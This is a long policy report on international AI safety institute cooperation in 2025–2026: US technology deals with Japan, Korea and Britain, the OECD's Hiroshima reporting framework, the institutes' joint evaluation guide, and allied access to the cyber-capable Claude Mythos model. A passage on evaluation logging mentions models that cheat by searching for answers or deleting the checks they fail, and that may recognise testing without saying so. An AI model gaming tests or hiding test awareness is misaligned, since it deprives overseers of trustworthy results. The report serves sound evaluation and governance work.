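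The ministries in charge of the two institutes did not sign the deal. The Japanese signatory is closely linked to J-AISI, because the council that guides the institute sits under the Cabinet Office. The White House science office has no similar formal position over the US centre.

The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations under either country's laws or international law, and it commits neither side to spending money. It uses "Participants" and "intend to" throughout, where a treaty would use "Parties" and "shall". It took effect once both sides had signed. They can change it by a joint written decision, and either can end it by written notice. The two sides would then agree on an end date, and if they could not, the memorandum would end 180 days after the notice.

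Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, who once worked on science agreements at the State Department, told McKenzie that the deals had much in common with non-binding statements on quantum cooperation from the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. He thought they could lead to significant collaboration with enough support. But he said tangible results might take years, since new projects might have to pass each side's full proposal and review process. The 2024 fact sheet was also non-binding, since it described only "political understandings".

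The wording is therefore good evidence of what the two governments wanted from their institutes, but not of what the institutes have done. Any joint project has to be funded from existing budgets, which is a constraint for an institute as small as J-AISI. The 2025 deal leaves existing agreements unchanged, so neither institute has to stop safety work it had already begun.

### South Korea

Kratsios signed the South Korean deal, also non-binding, with science minister Bae Kyung-hoon at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju. Its AI plans cover exports across the stack, data prepared for AI, safety standards and the protection of computing resources, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. The US centre and South Korea's AI Safety Institute are to work together on metrology and standards. The South Korean plans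 therefore still include safety, which the Japanese plans had dropped.

Each government described the deal to its own public as a national gain. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* presents coordinated exports as a way to "advance American interests" and describes both Asian institute partnerships as refocused on measurement and standards. It also promises to work with South Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and digital platforms, especially barriers to new ways of hosting data. Asia Business Daily's *Korea and U.S. to Jointly Foster AI, Quantum, Space, and Bio* (2025) reports that South Korea's presidential AI adviser, Ha Jungwoo, said AI research and exports with the United States would help his country become one of the world's top three AI powers. The article also describes plans for an Asian AI ecosystem as made with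 China in mind.

The deal was also a small part of a large trade visit. On the same day, Korean Air agreed to buy 103 Boeing aircraft for $36.2 billion, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the trip. Officials negotiating on that scale have many things to trade, and the institutes' work is unlikely to be their top priority.

In February 2026 Bae and Kratsios agreed to set up a working group to carry out the deal. The science ministry and the US State Department would coordinate the group, with subcommittees for particular technologies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026). The group was due to report to a joint science committee in the second half of the year.

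In June 2026, without waiting for the working group, the Korean institute signed its own memorandum with OpenAI on assessing AI in high-risk sectors. The two will share evaluation methods and benchmarks (MLex, *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety*, 2026). The memorandum is more specific than the clause between governments, and it gives the institute an American partner that has models to test.

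### The suspended British deal

The British text is the closest of the three to the institutes' earlier work. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, the two governments plan to use their expertise in "metrology and evaluations" to encourage adoption and improve their collective security. The clause on the institutes focuses on the abilities of the most advanced models, which the British institute is best at testing. The governments also want to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, but their export list does not include standards.

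The signed UK–US text uses "advancing" where the US–Japan text uses "advancing and refocusing", but the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. British ministers had reason to avoid "refocusing", because they had insisted in February that their institute's work would not change when its name did. The difference is small, since both texts list nearly the same tasks.

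A condition near the end of the British memorandum proved more important than its wording on AI. The deal becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate trade agreement between Britain and the United States. This condition, which the Japanese deal lacks, made the British deal depend on disputes in which the institutes had no part.

The United States used this link within three months. In mid-December 2025 officials confirmed that it had suspended the deal, and the British side said the Americans had been pressing for trade concessions outside technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Kratsios tied any revival to progress in the wider trade talks, as TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* reported. The two countries disagreed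 over Britain's online safety regulation, its restrictions on American farm products, and its Digital Services Tax, a 2% charge on large firms' revenue from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces.

The deal had not come back into full operation by late October 2026. Talks restarted in February, but efforts to settle the tax and the online safety rules were still stalled, according to Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. After a visit to Washington in June, techUK (2026), a trade association for British technology firms, described the governments as still in discussions on "developing" the deal. Meanwhile companies had abandoned some of the investments linked to it, out of £31 billion announced at the start. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, has been willing to discuss the tax. Kirkwood asks whether his government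 will trade away its power to regulate digital firms and what Britain would gain in return. Britain has also looked to Brussels. In November it agreed with the EU to launch a partnership that could cover AI safety and security, according to techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*

The British and American institutes kept working together during the suspension. In July 2026, with the deal still in doubt, they published a joint test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. They could do so because their cooperation began with the April 2024 agreement, and the 2025 memorandum does not change existing agreements. This is the best available evidence of how much the deals add to the institutes' technical work, and it suggests that they add little.

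The deals might still protect such work, because an American administration that distrusts the language of AI safety is less likely to cancel a partnership it has itself described as promoting innovation. But the deals could also make the partnership vulnerable to disputes over farm products or taxes, and a test of a new model cannot easily wait for a round of trade talks to finish.

### Where the research money went

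The Japanese deal has no trade condition and produced more visible results, but almost none involve the institutes. When Trump hosted Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, in March 2026, the two governments agreed on a plan for critical minerals and announced a second round of Japanese investments in the United States, including up to $40 billion for small nuclear reactors. Japan also planned to strengthen its screening of foreign investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the meeting mentions the Technology Prosperity Deal once, in connection with supply chains for biotechnology and medicines.

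The March plans included AI as a tool for scientists. The US Department of Energy and Japan's education and science ministry had signed a statement of intent on AI for scientific discovery, high-performance computing and quantum technology. Argonne National Laboratory, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, Fujitsu and NVIDIA agreed to develop computing architectures together. The White House did not mention J-AISI or the US centre.

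On 4 June the two governments expanded the statement of intent into a much larger plan. Japan became the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission, a U.S. programme that aims to use AI and advanced computing to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, subject to future budgets, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions will have access to powerful computers in both countries, including Japan's Fugaku. The plan is also meant to help the two countries keep an advantage over China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. to Collaborate on AI-Driven Scientific Development*.

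The energy department describes the partnership as building on the Technology Prosperity Deal. The billion dollars is by far the largest sum attached to the Japanese deal's AI plans. The department does not name either safety institute as a participant. The nearest connection is RIKEN, which also takes part in J-AISI's work. Japan's economy ministry, which shares responsibility for J-AISI's host agency, also joined the announcement.

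Part of the explanation is that ministries with research budgets can turn a general promise into a programme by paying their own laboratories, while J-AISI writes guides and the US centre tests models. Still, the institutes could have contributed. Early projects include laboratories in which AI and robots carry out experiments by themselves, and biotechnology is one of the programme's fields. Somebody will have to decide how much such a system may do without a person checking, and institutes that already test AI agents and biological risks are obvious candidates to advise.

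In early October 2026 the United States and Japan agreed to deepen their cooperation on AI and most of the deal's other subjects, to secure supply chains and set standards for emerging technologies, according to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026). The memorandum's task for the institutes concerns standards, so this was the follow-up most likely to involve them.

Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation* reported that on 7 October, after a two-day meeting in Washington, the Japan-U.S. Business Council and the U.S.-Japan Business Council urged cooperation between "our respective AI safety institutes" so that divided rules would not hold back innovation. The councils also recommended that the two governments promote risk management based on the Hiroshima AI Process, which the 2025 memorandum had left out.

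The business leaders were asking for something the governments had promised almost a year earlier. This suggests that companies had not yet seen much benefit, but it does not prove that the institutes had done nothing, because lobby groups often call for things that are already happening. Companies want to avoid repeating evaluations, so they have a commercial reason to support the institutes' work on common methods, although they have less reason to want common tests that would delay a release.

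Japan's institute has also found partners elsewhere, and it held a workshop with its South Korean counterpart in October 2026.

### Pooled research money: the Alignment Project

The UK institute has tried a different way of combining science with national promotion. Its Alignment Project pools money from governments, charities and companies to fund research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their developers intend. The British government announced the project in summer 2025. By February 2026 the fund had over £27 million, and the institute awarded the first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A second round was due in summer 2026.

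The foreign public backers are the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Other supporters include two British public research funders, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which pledged £5.6 million. Researchers receive money, computing power and advice from the institute's scientists. An advisory board led by researchers including Yoshua Bengio guides the project.

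The sum is less than a twentieth the size of the planned Genesis partnership, and provides at most about £450,000 per project if the whole fund goes to the first 60. But a safety institute runs the scheme, and one of its counterparts in the Network helps support it. Partners can add money without negotiating a treaty or trade agreement, and a tariff dispute gives none of them an obvious reason to leave. Alignment research is also easier to share than test results, because a paper on how to supervise a model need not reveal any company's secrets.

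National advantage is also part of the Alignment Project. The British government presented the February announcement as confirming that the country was a world leader in frontier AI research, and argued that alignment would make people trust AI and use it more. The UK later made a separate partnership with Canada. Unlike the Technology Prosperity Deals, the project brings a promotional benefit that depends on the research being good, so the institute can promote the UK and advance alignment with the same work.

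The companies' contributions are harder to defend. The institute already needs the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, and now they also help fund research that it directs. This makes the institute more dependent on companies whose products it examines. It does not give them control over the grants, however, and £5.6 million is a small amount to OpenAI. Leading developers also have the most direct use for alignment research, so it is reasonable for them to pay for some of it. A larger share from governments would reduce the institute's dependence, but of the institutes that the Technology Prosperity Deals connect, only the British one is among the project's named backers.

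## December 2025 to July 2026: company reports and common test methods

The technology deals of autumn 2025 each linked the US centre with one ally, while two larger groups of governments worked on common methods. The OECD, on the G7's behalf, collected companies' own reports on how they manage AI risks under the Hiroshima code of conduct, and in May 2026 it launched a simpler questionnaire to attract smaller firms. The Network of institutes dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and finished its first guide to testing models in July 2026. The two efforts could support each other, because a company's claims about its safeguards are more useful when someone can test them, but so far they have been largely separate.

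### The Hiroshima questionnaire

In March 2024 the G7's ministers asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer, according to CAIDP, and the OECD opened it for general use in February 2025. An organisation can take part if it develops or deploys advanced AI and its home country belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI.

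Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (the initials stand for Hiroshima AI Process), count 39 questions in the first version. They fall into seven sections:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks;
- how it manages those risks and secures its information;
- what it publishes about its systems' abilities and limits;
- how it governs itself and handles incidents;
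- how it marks AI-generated content;
- what safety research it does or pays for;
- how it helps society benefit from AI.

Most of the questions are open-ended and the OECD set no page limit, so each organisation decides how much to write and whether to describe a single model or the whole firm.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The organisation attests to that itself and must report again every year. In return, the OECD displays the organisation's name and logo under a "HAIP Brand", which the OECD describes as neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the organisation follows the code.

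### The first 25 reports

Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said in Paris in May 2026 that 25 companies had published reports in the first year. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy, called this a modest record for a G7 project. Nine of the 25 were Japanese, seven were American, and one was a preparatory school in South Korea. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part, so the framework reached the American developers whose models the institutes most want to test.

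The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* covers the first 20 reports. Many organisations reported using red-teaming and AI tools to look for faults. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Firms that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while firms that sell to other businesses mostly put such information in contracts. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and similar marks of origin, but few organisations used them. Several participants said that writing their reports had been useful because their technical, legal and executive staff had to work out who was responsible for what.

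Bogen and colleagues studied the first 24 reports and found much less in them for an outside reader than for the company. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed it with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A customer comparing two suppliers might therefore find that one report describes the firm's ethics committee and the other describes a chatbot.

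The wording of the questions made this worse. Many took the form "Does your organisation do X?", and companies answered that they did. On privacy, for example, they reported having policies but gave little detail on how they remove personal information from training data. Most did not distinguish measures already in use from planned ones, and they described red-teaming without giving error rates or scores. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which have the most staff to write such a report, sometimes gave the least detail and instead linked to documents on their own websites. Those documents may be thorough, but the companies can change them at any time, which makes it hard to see how their practices change from year to year.

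Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because they thought it would penalise honesty and deter others from joining. The objection is reasonable as long as nobody checks the answers, since a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that kept quiet about the same weakness. If someone did check, the objection would be much weaker.

### The simplified version and the second round

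The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. OECD (2026) describes a more structured questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them, and organisations that only use them. The questionnaire also covers agents and lets organisations refer to the testing tools in an existing OECD catalogue. More questions are now multiple choice, which saves small firms time and should make the reports easier to compare.

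These changes address several of the complaints about the first version, but the OECD still states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Its table of reports shows who took part in each round, up to 19 November 2026.

| Home country | First round, 2025 | Second round, October and November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
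| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Others | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

France accounts for the whole increase, as the total outside France was 25 in both rounds. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch, and its ten reporting organisations range from small software firms to RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. The simpler form may have helped, but the table suggests that a government recruiting its own firms helped more. No organisation from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has reported in either round.

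More than 50 organisations pledged at the launch to use the new version, but by 19 November fewer than half had done so. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so these organisations may still submit theirs. Its rules allow it to delist an organisation that has not reported for more than a year, but SoftBank's report of April 2025 was still in the table.

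### The Friends Group in Tokyo and J-AISI's part

Japan has tried to involve more countries through the Friends Group, which held its second in-person meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, co-hosted by the OECD and the World Bank. Of the group's 66 members, 34 sent delegations, and 190 people attended, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, including Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Peru and Norway. Japan was the only G7 member among the nine. The Philippines, Senegal and Peru had joined the group between early December and mid-February, according to the ministry's Japanese-language progress report, *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告* (2026).

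The meeting produced an action plan of voluntary projects, each with named leaders. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) lists workshops on the reporting framework, seminars, and courses at a World Bank academy that will teach AI skills to officials and others from member countries. Some entries are new work, such as a plan by Singapore and Japan to compare the Hiroshima code point by point with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. Others describe what companies were already doing, such as the transparency cards that Autodesk, a maker of design software, has published for its products, and Anthropic's existing web page of safety evaluations.

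J-AISI does not lead any of the projects, although one of them, a study of how the Hiroshima rules fit with other frameworks, is close to the crosswalk work J-AISI had been doing since 2024. Japan's communications ministry, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the South Korean preparatory school lead that study. This may be because the communications ministry organises the Friends Group, while J-AISI sits inside an agency that answers to other ministries.

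The institute's main contribution came two months earlier, on 15 and 16 January 2026, when J-AISI and the Cabinet Office held a meeting in Hiroshima. Japan AISI's *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* announced it as a place for safety institutes, large technology companies and start-ups to exchange views. The programme for the public first day had a session on the Hiroshima AI Process, followed by presentations from companies, foreign institutes and international organisations. The second day was closed. Going by the programme, the forum brought together the people who collect company reports and the people who test models.

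Japan has commercial reasons for keeping the process going. At the close of the Tokyo meeting, parliamentary vice-minister Tomoaki Shimada called AI a pillar of the country's growth strategy and promised public and private investment in trustworthy AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony*, 2026). Japanese firms have filed more reports across the two rounds than firms from any other country. If governments in South-East Asia or Africa came to expect a Hiroshima report from their suppliers, the firms that filed would already have one.

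### Whether an institute checks the reports

No safety institute has a role in checking the reports. The OECD can delist an organisation if its conduct does not match its report or if the information in the report was inaccurate. It does not look for such cases itself, so it depends on journalists, researchers, rivals or governments to find them.

The institutes are well placed to find some inaccuracies in the company reports. The British and American bodies have tested unreleased models from several of the reporting companies, and they know how long it took to get past the safeguards. But companies grant this access voluntarily, so an institute that publicly contradicted a company's report might not get to test its next model. Testing also cannot verify answers to many of the 39 questions, such as who sits on a risk committee, and most of the organizations reporting in the second round do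 not build frontier models.

Bogen and colleagues make a less ambitious proposal, that companies state whether anyone has independently audited parts of the report, who did it, when, and what they found. An institute would then only have to confirm that it had tested a given model, without publishing a score. This would not reveal a bad result that the company and the institute both kept quiet about, but it would show which claims somebody had examined. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that governments in the Friends Group count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems, which would give companies a reason to submit to more scrutiny. The campaign group CAIDP thinks voluntary reports cannot do enough in any form, and in June 2025 it urged G7 leaders to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

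### The Network drops "safety"

The institutes' Network worked on how to measure a model so that others can trust the result. Its members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. On 9 December, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator.

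In February 2026 the members published eight points on which they agreed and five on which they did not. Most of the agreed points are sound laboratory practice. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, explain their methods so others can repeat them, give the uncertainty in their figures, check transcripts for errors, and write headline findings that non-specialists can understand. The joint tests of 2025 had also given the members good reason to agree that evaluators should consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

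The open questions, as UK AISI lists them, were:

1. whether evaluations should rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm;
2. what testers should do first when money, staff and time are short;
3. which information they should share and which they should withhold;
4. how flexible a standard template for reports should be;
5. how to test a complete AI system and not only the model inside it.

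The members met again at a summit in India that month, and in July they met in Seoul alongside another research conference. By then they had finished a joint guide, and several members had written papers on the open questions.

### The best-practice document

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guide from the Network, now called NAAIMES, covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. It is for third-party evaluators, the firms and agencies that test models for governments and businesses. The members built it on the US centre's draft guide to automated benchmarks and added more on topics such as elicitation, which means getting a model to show its real ability.

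Evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing, for example to compare two models or to judge how much a model could help a hacker. They then define exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out, in terms specific enough to test, such as "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" rather than "intelligence". The purpose also affects the choice of score. A company testing a system that sorts job applications would need different measures depending on whether it cares more about not missing strong candidates or about not letting weak ones through.

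**Choice of benchmark.** Evaluators next survey the existing benchmarks and reject unsuitable ones. A benchmark is saturated when all the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. The school mathematics test in the Network's 2024 pilot was probably saturated. Evaluators should also ask whether the questions might have been in a model's training data and whether there is a human score to compare with. NAAIMES also warns that testers who have decided to use automated marking tend to favour whatever software can mark, even if it is not quite what they wanted to know.

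NAAIMES distinguishes how answers are marked from how models produce them. The marking should be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly for another, whose low score would then reveal little about its ability. If the test compares how well models handle a particular prompt, however, the prompt has to stay the same.

**Elicitation.** Evaluators can improve a model's score by rewording instructions, changing its settings or letting it reason for longer, but they risk tuning the set-up to fit the particular questions in the test. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups: two to five for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30%, which testers have not looked at before, for a single final test.

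Splitting a small benchmark makes the final score less precise. The Network's own hacking exercise in 2025 used 40 professional-level tasks. Holding back a quarter would leave ten for the final score. If a model solved five of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 76%, too wide to distinguish a weak hacker from a strong one. NAAIMES acknowledges that its percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more. Testers with small benchmarks therefore have to choose between a clean result and a precise one, or write more tasks, which the guide does not cover.

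Testers should log every input, output and decision by the automated judge, along with the model version, the company that served the model and the exact version of the test code. Without these logs, the teams in the pilot could not have explained why their scores differed. Logs also expose models that cheat by searching for the answers online or deleting the checks they fail. They may show that a model has noticed it is being tested, although NAAIMES cautions that a model may notice without writing that it has. Some providers run a compressed version of a model to save money, so two institutes may unknowingly test different versions of what is nominally the same model.

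### One model, four scores

The guide also notes that the number of attempts affects the result, and a worked example shows by how much. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task on 30% of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It fails any one attempt with probability 0.7, so it fails ten in a row with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

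1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

An institute that allows one attempt at a task would report a 30% success rate, while an institute that allows ten would report 97% for the same model and task. Other scoring methods would give different rates.

| How the institute counts a success | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% |
| A majority of five attempts succeed | 16% |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds | 83% |
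| At least one of ten attempts succeeds | 97% |

All four figures are correct, and which one a government needs depends on its question. An attacker who can retry freely needs to succeed only once, so the last row best indicates the danger. A hospital that wants a model to recognise an intrusion needs it to be right the first time, so it would look at the first row.

For a single task, readers can convert a success rate over several attempts into a rate per attempt if they know the number of attempts. If a model has probability P of solving the task at least once in k independent attempts, its success rate per attempt is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k). This conversion does not work for the average over a whole benchmark. For example, one model might always solve half the tasks and never solve the rest, while another has an even chance on every task. With one attempt per task, both score 50% on average.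 With ten, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. Readers need the results for each task to tell the two models apart, and they do not have them when an institute publishes only the average. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that misreads a task may misread it in the same way every time, in which case extra attempts help less than the formula predicts.

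NAAIMES advises evaluators to document the number of attempts and how they combined them, but does not prescribe a number. Two institutes could both follow the guide and still publish scores of 30% and 97%, though their governments could see from the documentation why the scores differed.

### Papers on the open questions

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues that people use AI through products that combine a model with filters, company data and tools. The weakness that makes a model invent a historical fact may make a customer-service chatbot invent a refund policy and an agent pay out the refund. The paper therefore recommends using the system as its users do, with its real tools and safeguards but no access to live accounts. The institute found no universal pass mark. It suggests naming the failures that nobody would accept and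 retesting until they stop, and otherwise comparing the system with its previous version or with human performance. It acknowledges that results are hard to compare across products, so realistic testing works against the comparability that the Network's guide is meant to provide.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, including about any relationship between the tester and the developer. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every result. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be better. By the usual statistical test, each model would need to answer about 600 questions before a four-point gap at that level was unlikely to be due to chance.

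The Canadian institute would withhold dangerous test questions, such as those on weapons, and methods of breaking safeguards from the public. It would also withhold a large share of ordinary benchmark questions so that developers cannot train on them. The public would get a general description of the results, the developer would get the detailed findings, and trusted bodies, such as members of the Network, could receive sensitive results under controls. Thurnherr's 2025 scheme would share less, keeping such findings from the Network.

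France's national institute addressed testing on a small budget. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) advises such testers to establish first what decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests to see whether anything justifies a deeper look. This is sensible for a small institute, but a light test can miss an ability that only careful elicitation would bring out. The safety unit of the EU's AI Office wrote a post for the same series about the risks that an evaluation tests for. The Canadian paper takes a middle position on report templates, calling them useful as long as they stay flexible, and recommends the US centre's template as an example.

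### Did the narrower remit save the Network?

The case for the new name and remit is that they gave the United States a reason to stay. The American institute had missed the Network's largest joint test in 2025, it had a new mandate to oppose burdensome foreign regulation, and the White House was rejecting global governance of AI. Yet in December the centre hosted the San Diego meeting. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, its parent agency, credited the centre with founding the Network, noted with satisfaction that the agreed points reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and promised that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. Without the United States, the Network would have lost the government closest to most of the leading developers. An administration hostile to regulation and an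 EU office that enforces a law can also work together on measurement, because neither has to accept the other's policy.

The announcements do not describe the renaming as a concession to the United States, so that explanation is an inference. The United Kingdom had its own reasons, having already removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025. The American centre had also remained a member after its mandate changed in June, while the network still had its old name.

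Critics, however, can point to what the Network no longer does. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets the change as a move from institutional safety frameworks towards comparable methods. Common ways of interpreting test results were one of the Network's founding priorities, but the NAAIMES guide excludes interpretation. It also excludes red-teaming, agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of how a model tends to behave. These methods address the fears governments voiced at Bletchley. The members' first common guide covers an older and easier kind of test than their last joint exercise, which was about agents. They had not even settled whether evaluations should rest on a theory of harm, which a group of safety institutes might have been expected to take for granted.

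The omissions may be temporary. UK AISI expects the next guidance to give particular attention to agents, and NAAIMES says it may cover the other methods later. There is also a good argument for starting with the basics, since governments could hardly have agreed on how to interpret a biological weapons test before settling how to count attempts.

The loss is more serious for the smaller members. The British and American institutes measured the hacking skill of a new Chinese model together in July 2026, outside the Network. Canada and Kenya get a better method from the Network, but they cannot learn from it what the strongest unreleased models can do. The Canadian paper's proposal to share sensitive results among members would partly fill that gap, but the guide that all ten members produced contains no equivalent.

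## April to July 2026: Claude Mythos, export controls and allied access

While the Network's members were finishing their guide to automated tests, governments were seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, an American model. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. In May the US Treasury promised Japan access. In June the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from two newer models of the same family, then lifted the ban within three weeks. The British and American institutes tested these models, but finance and trade officials made most of the decisions about which allies could use them.

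### The restricted release and the British tests

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic set up a programme called Project Glasswing with Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations. Members could use Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own products before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first group of about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Banks and power companies in the programme could therefore start repairs earlier than those in countries whose firms were outside it.

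The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether it could attack a power station. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

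The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had initial access, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Governments without access to the model could still read these results, and Britain could teach its partners how to test a model like Mythos, though it had no right to give them the model. In late April, Kendall, then technology secretary, offered to work with "middle powers" on AI security and said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute. Reuters reported that Britain would publish best practice on evaluation at the institutes' July meeting. Kendall also insisted that the offer would not weaken the relationship with the United States, whose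 five largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI.

### How Japan got access

Japan's effort to get access began with its banks. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted an emergency proposal in response to mid-April reports that the US government was discussing the threat with Anthropic and financial institutions, party lawmaker Taira said in Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”*. On 24 April Satsuki Katayama, the minister of finance and financial services, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the National Cybersecurity Office. She said the threat was already present, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

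Katayama raised the matter with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, over dinner in Tokyo on 11 May and at a meeting the next morning. According to her account, which Japan's Financial Services Agency published, she told Bessent that allies should respond together, and he agreed. *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (May 12, 2026)* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Finance, lists AI-related cyber threats alongside exchange rates, the Middle East and critical minerals. Bessent said the Japanese government and financial institutions would have access within two weeks, according to Kyodo News' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. In the meantime, the Financial Services Agency urged banks to take short-term precautions, including the option of suspending their own systems.

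On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It said it had spent several weeks working with the US government and others on the expansion. Katayama announced the same evening that the new organisations included the Japanese government and some of the country's financial institutions. Japan's Financial Services Agency recorded her saying that her ministry had agreed this with the US Treasury. The next morning she noted that it had taken a little over three weeks instead of the promised two.

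The other countries were also friendly to the United States. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing a Financial Times report, names 14 of them, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India and South Korea. Access evidently did not depend on membership in the institutes' Network. The list, though incomplete, includes the non-members India, Switzerland and New Zealand and omits the members Britain, Kenya and Singapore.

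There is no public evidence that J-AISI helped to negotiate Japan's access. Katayama attributed the access to the agreement with the Treasury, and the institute was not among the bodies she named at the April meeting. Taira said that J-AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office would help the Financial Services Agency, and that the institute would join a public-private council on cyberdefence, but he was describing his party's plans, so his remarks do not show what J-AISI did. The institute may have used Mythos later, since the government as a whole had access.

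Japan also relied on the British institute's judgement. In late May, some major Japanese institutions gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through private arrangements. When a reporter asked whether this mattered as much as Mythos, Katayama said it was meaningful because the UK institute had recognised GPT-5.5 as passing a certain threshold (Japan's Financial Services Agency, 2026). Japan's own institute could have made a similar judgement if it had been able to evaluate frontier models.

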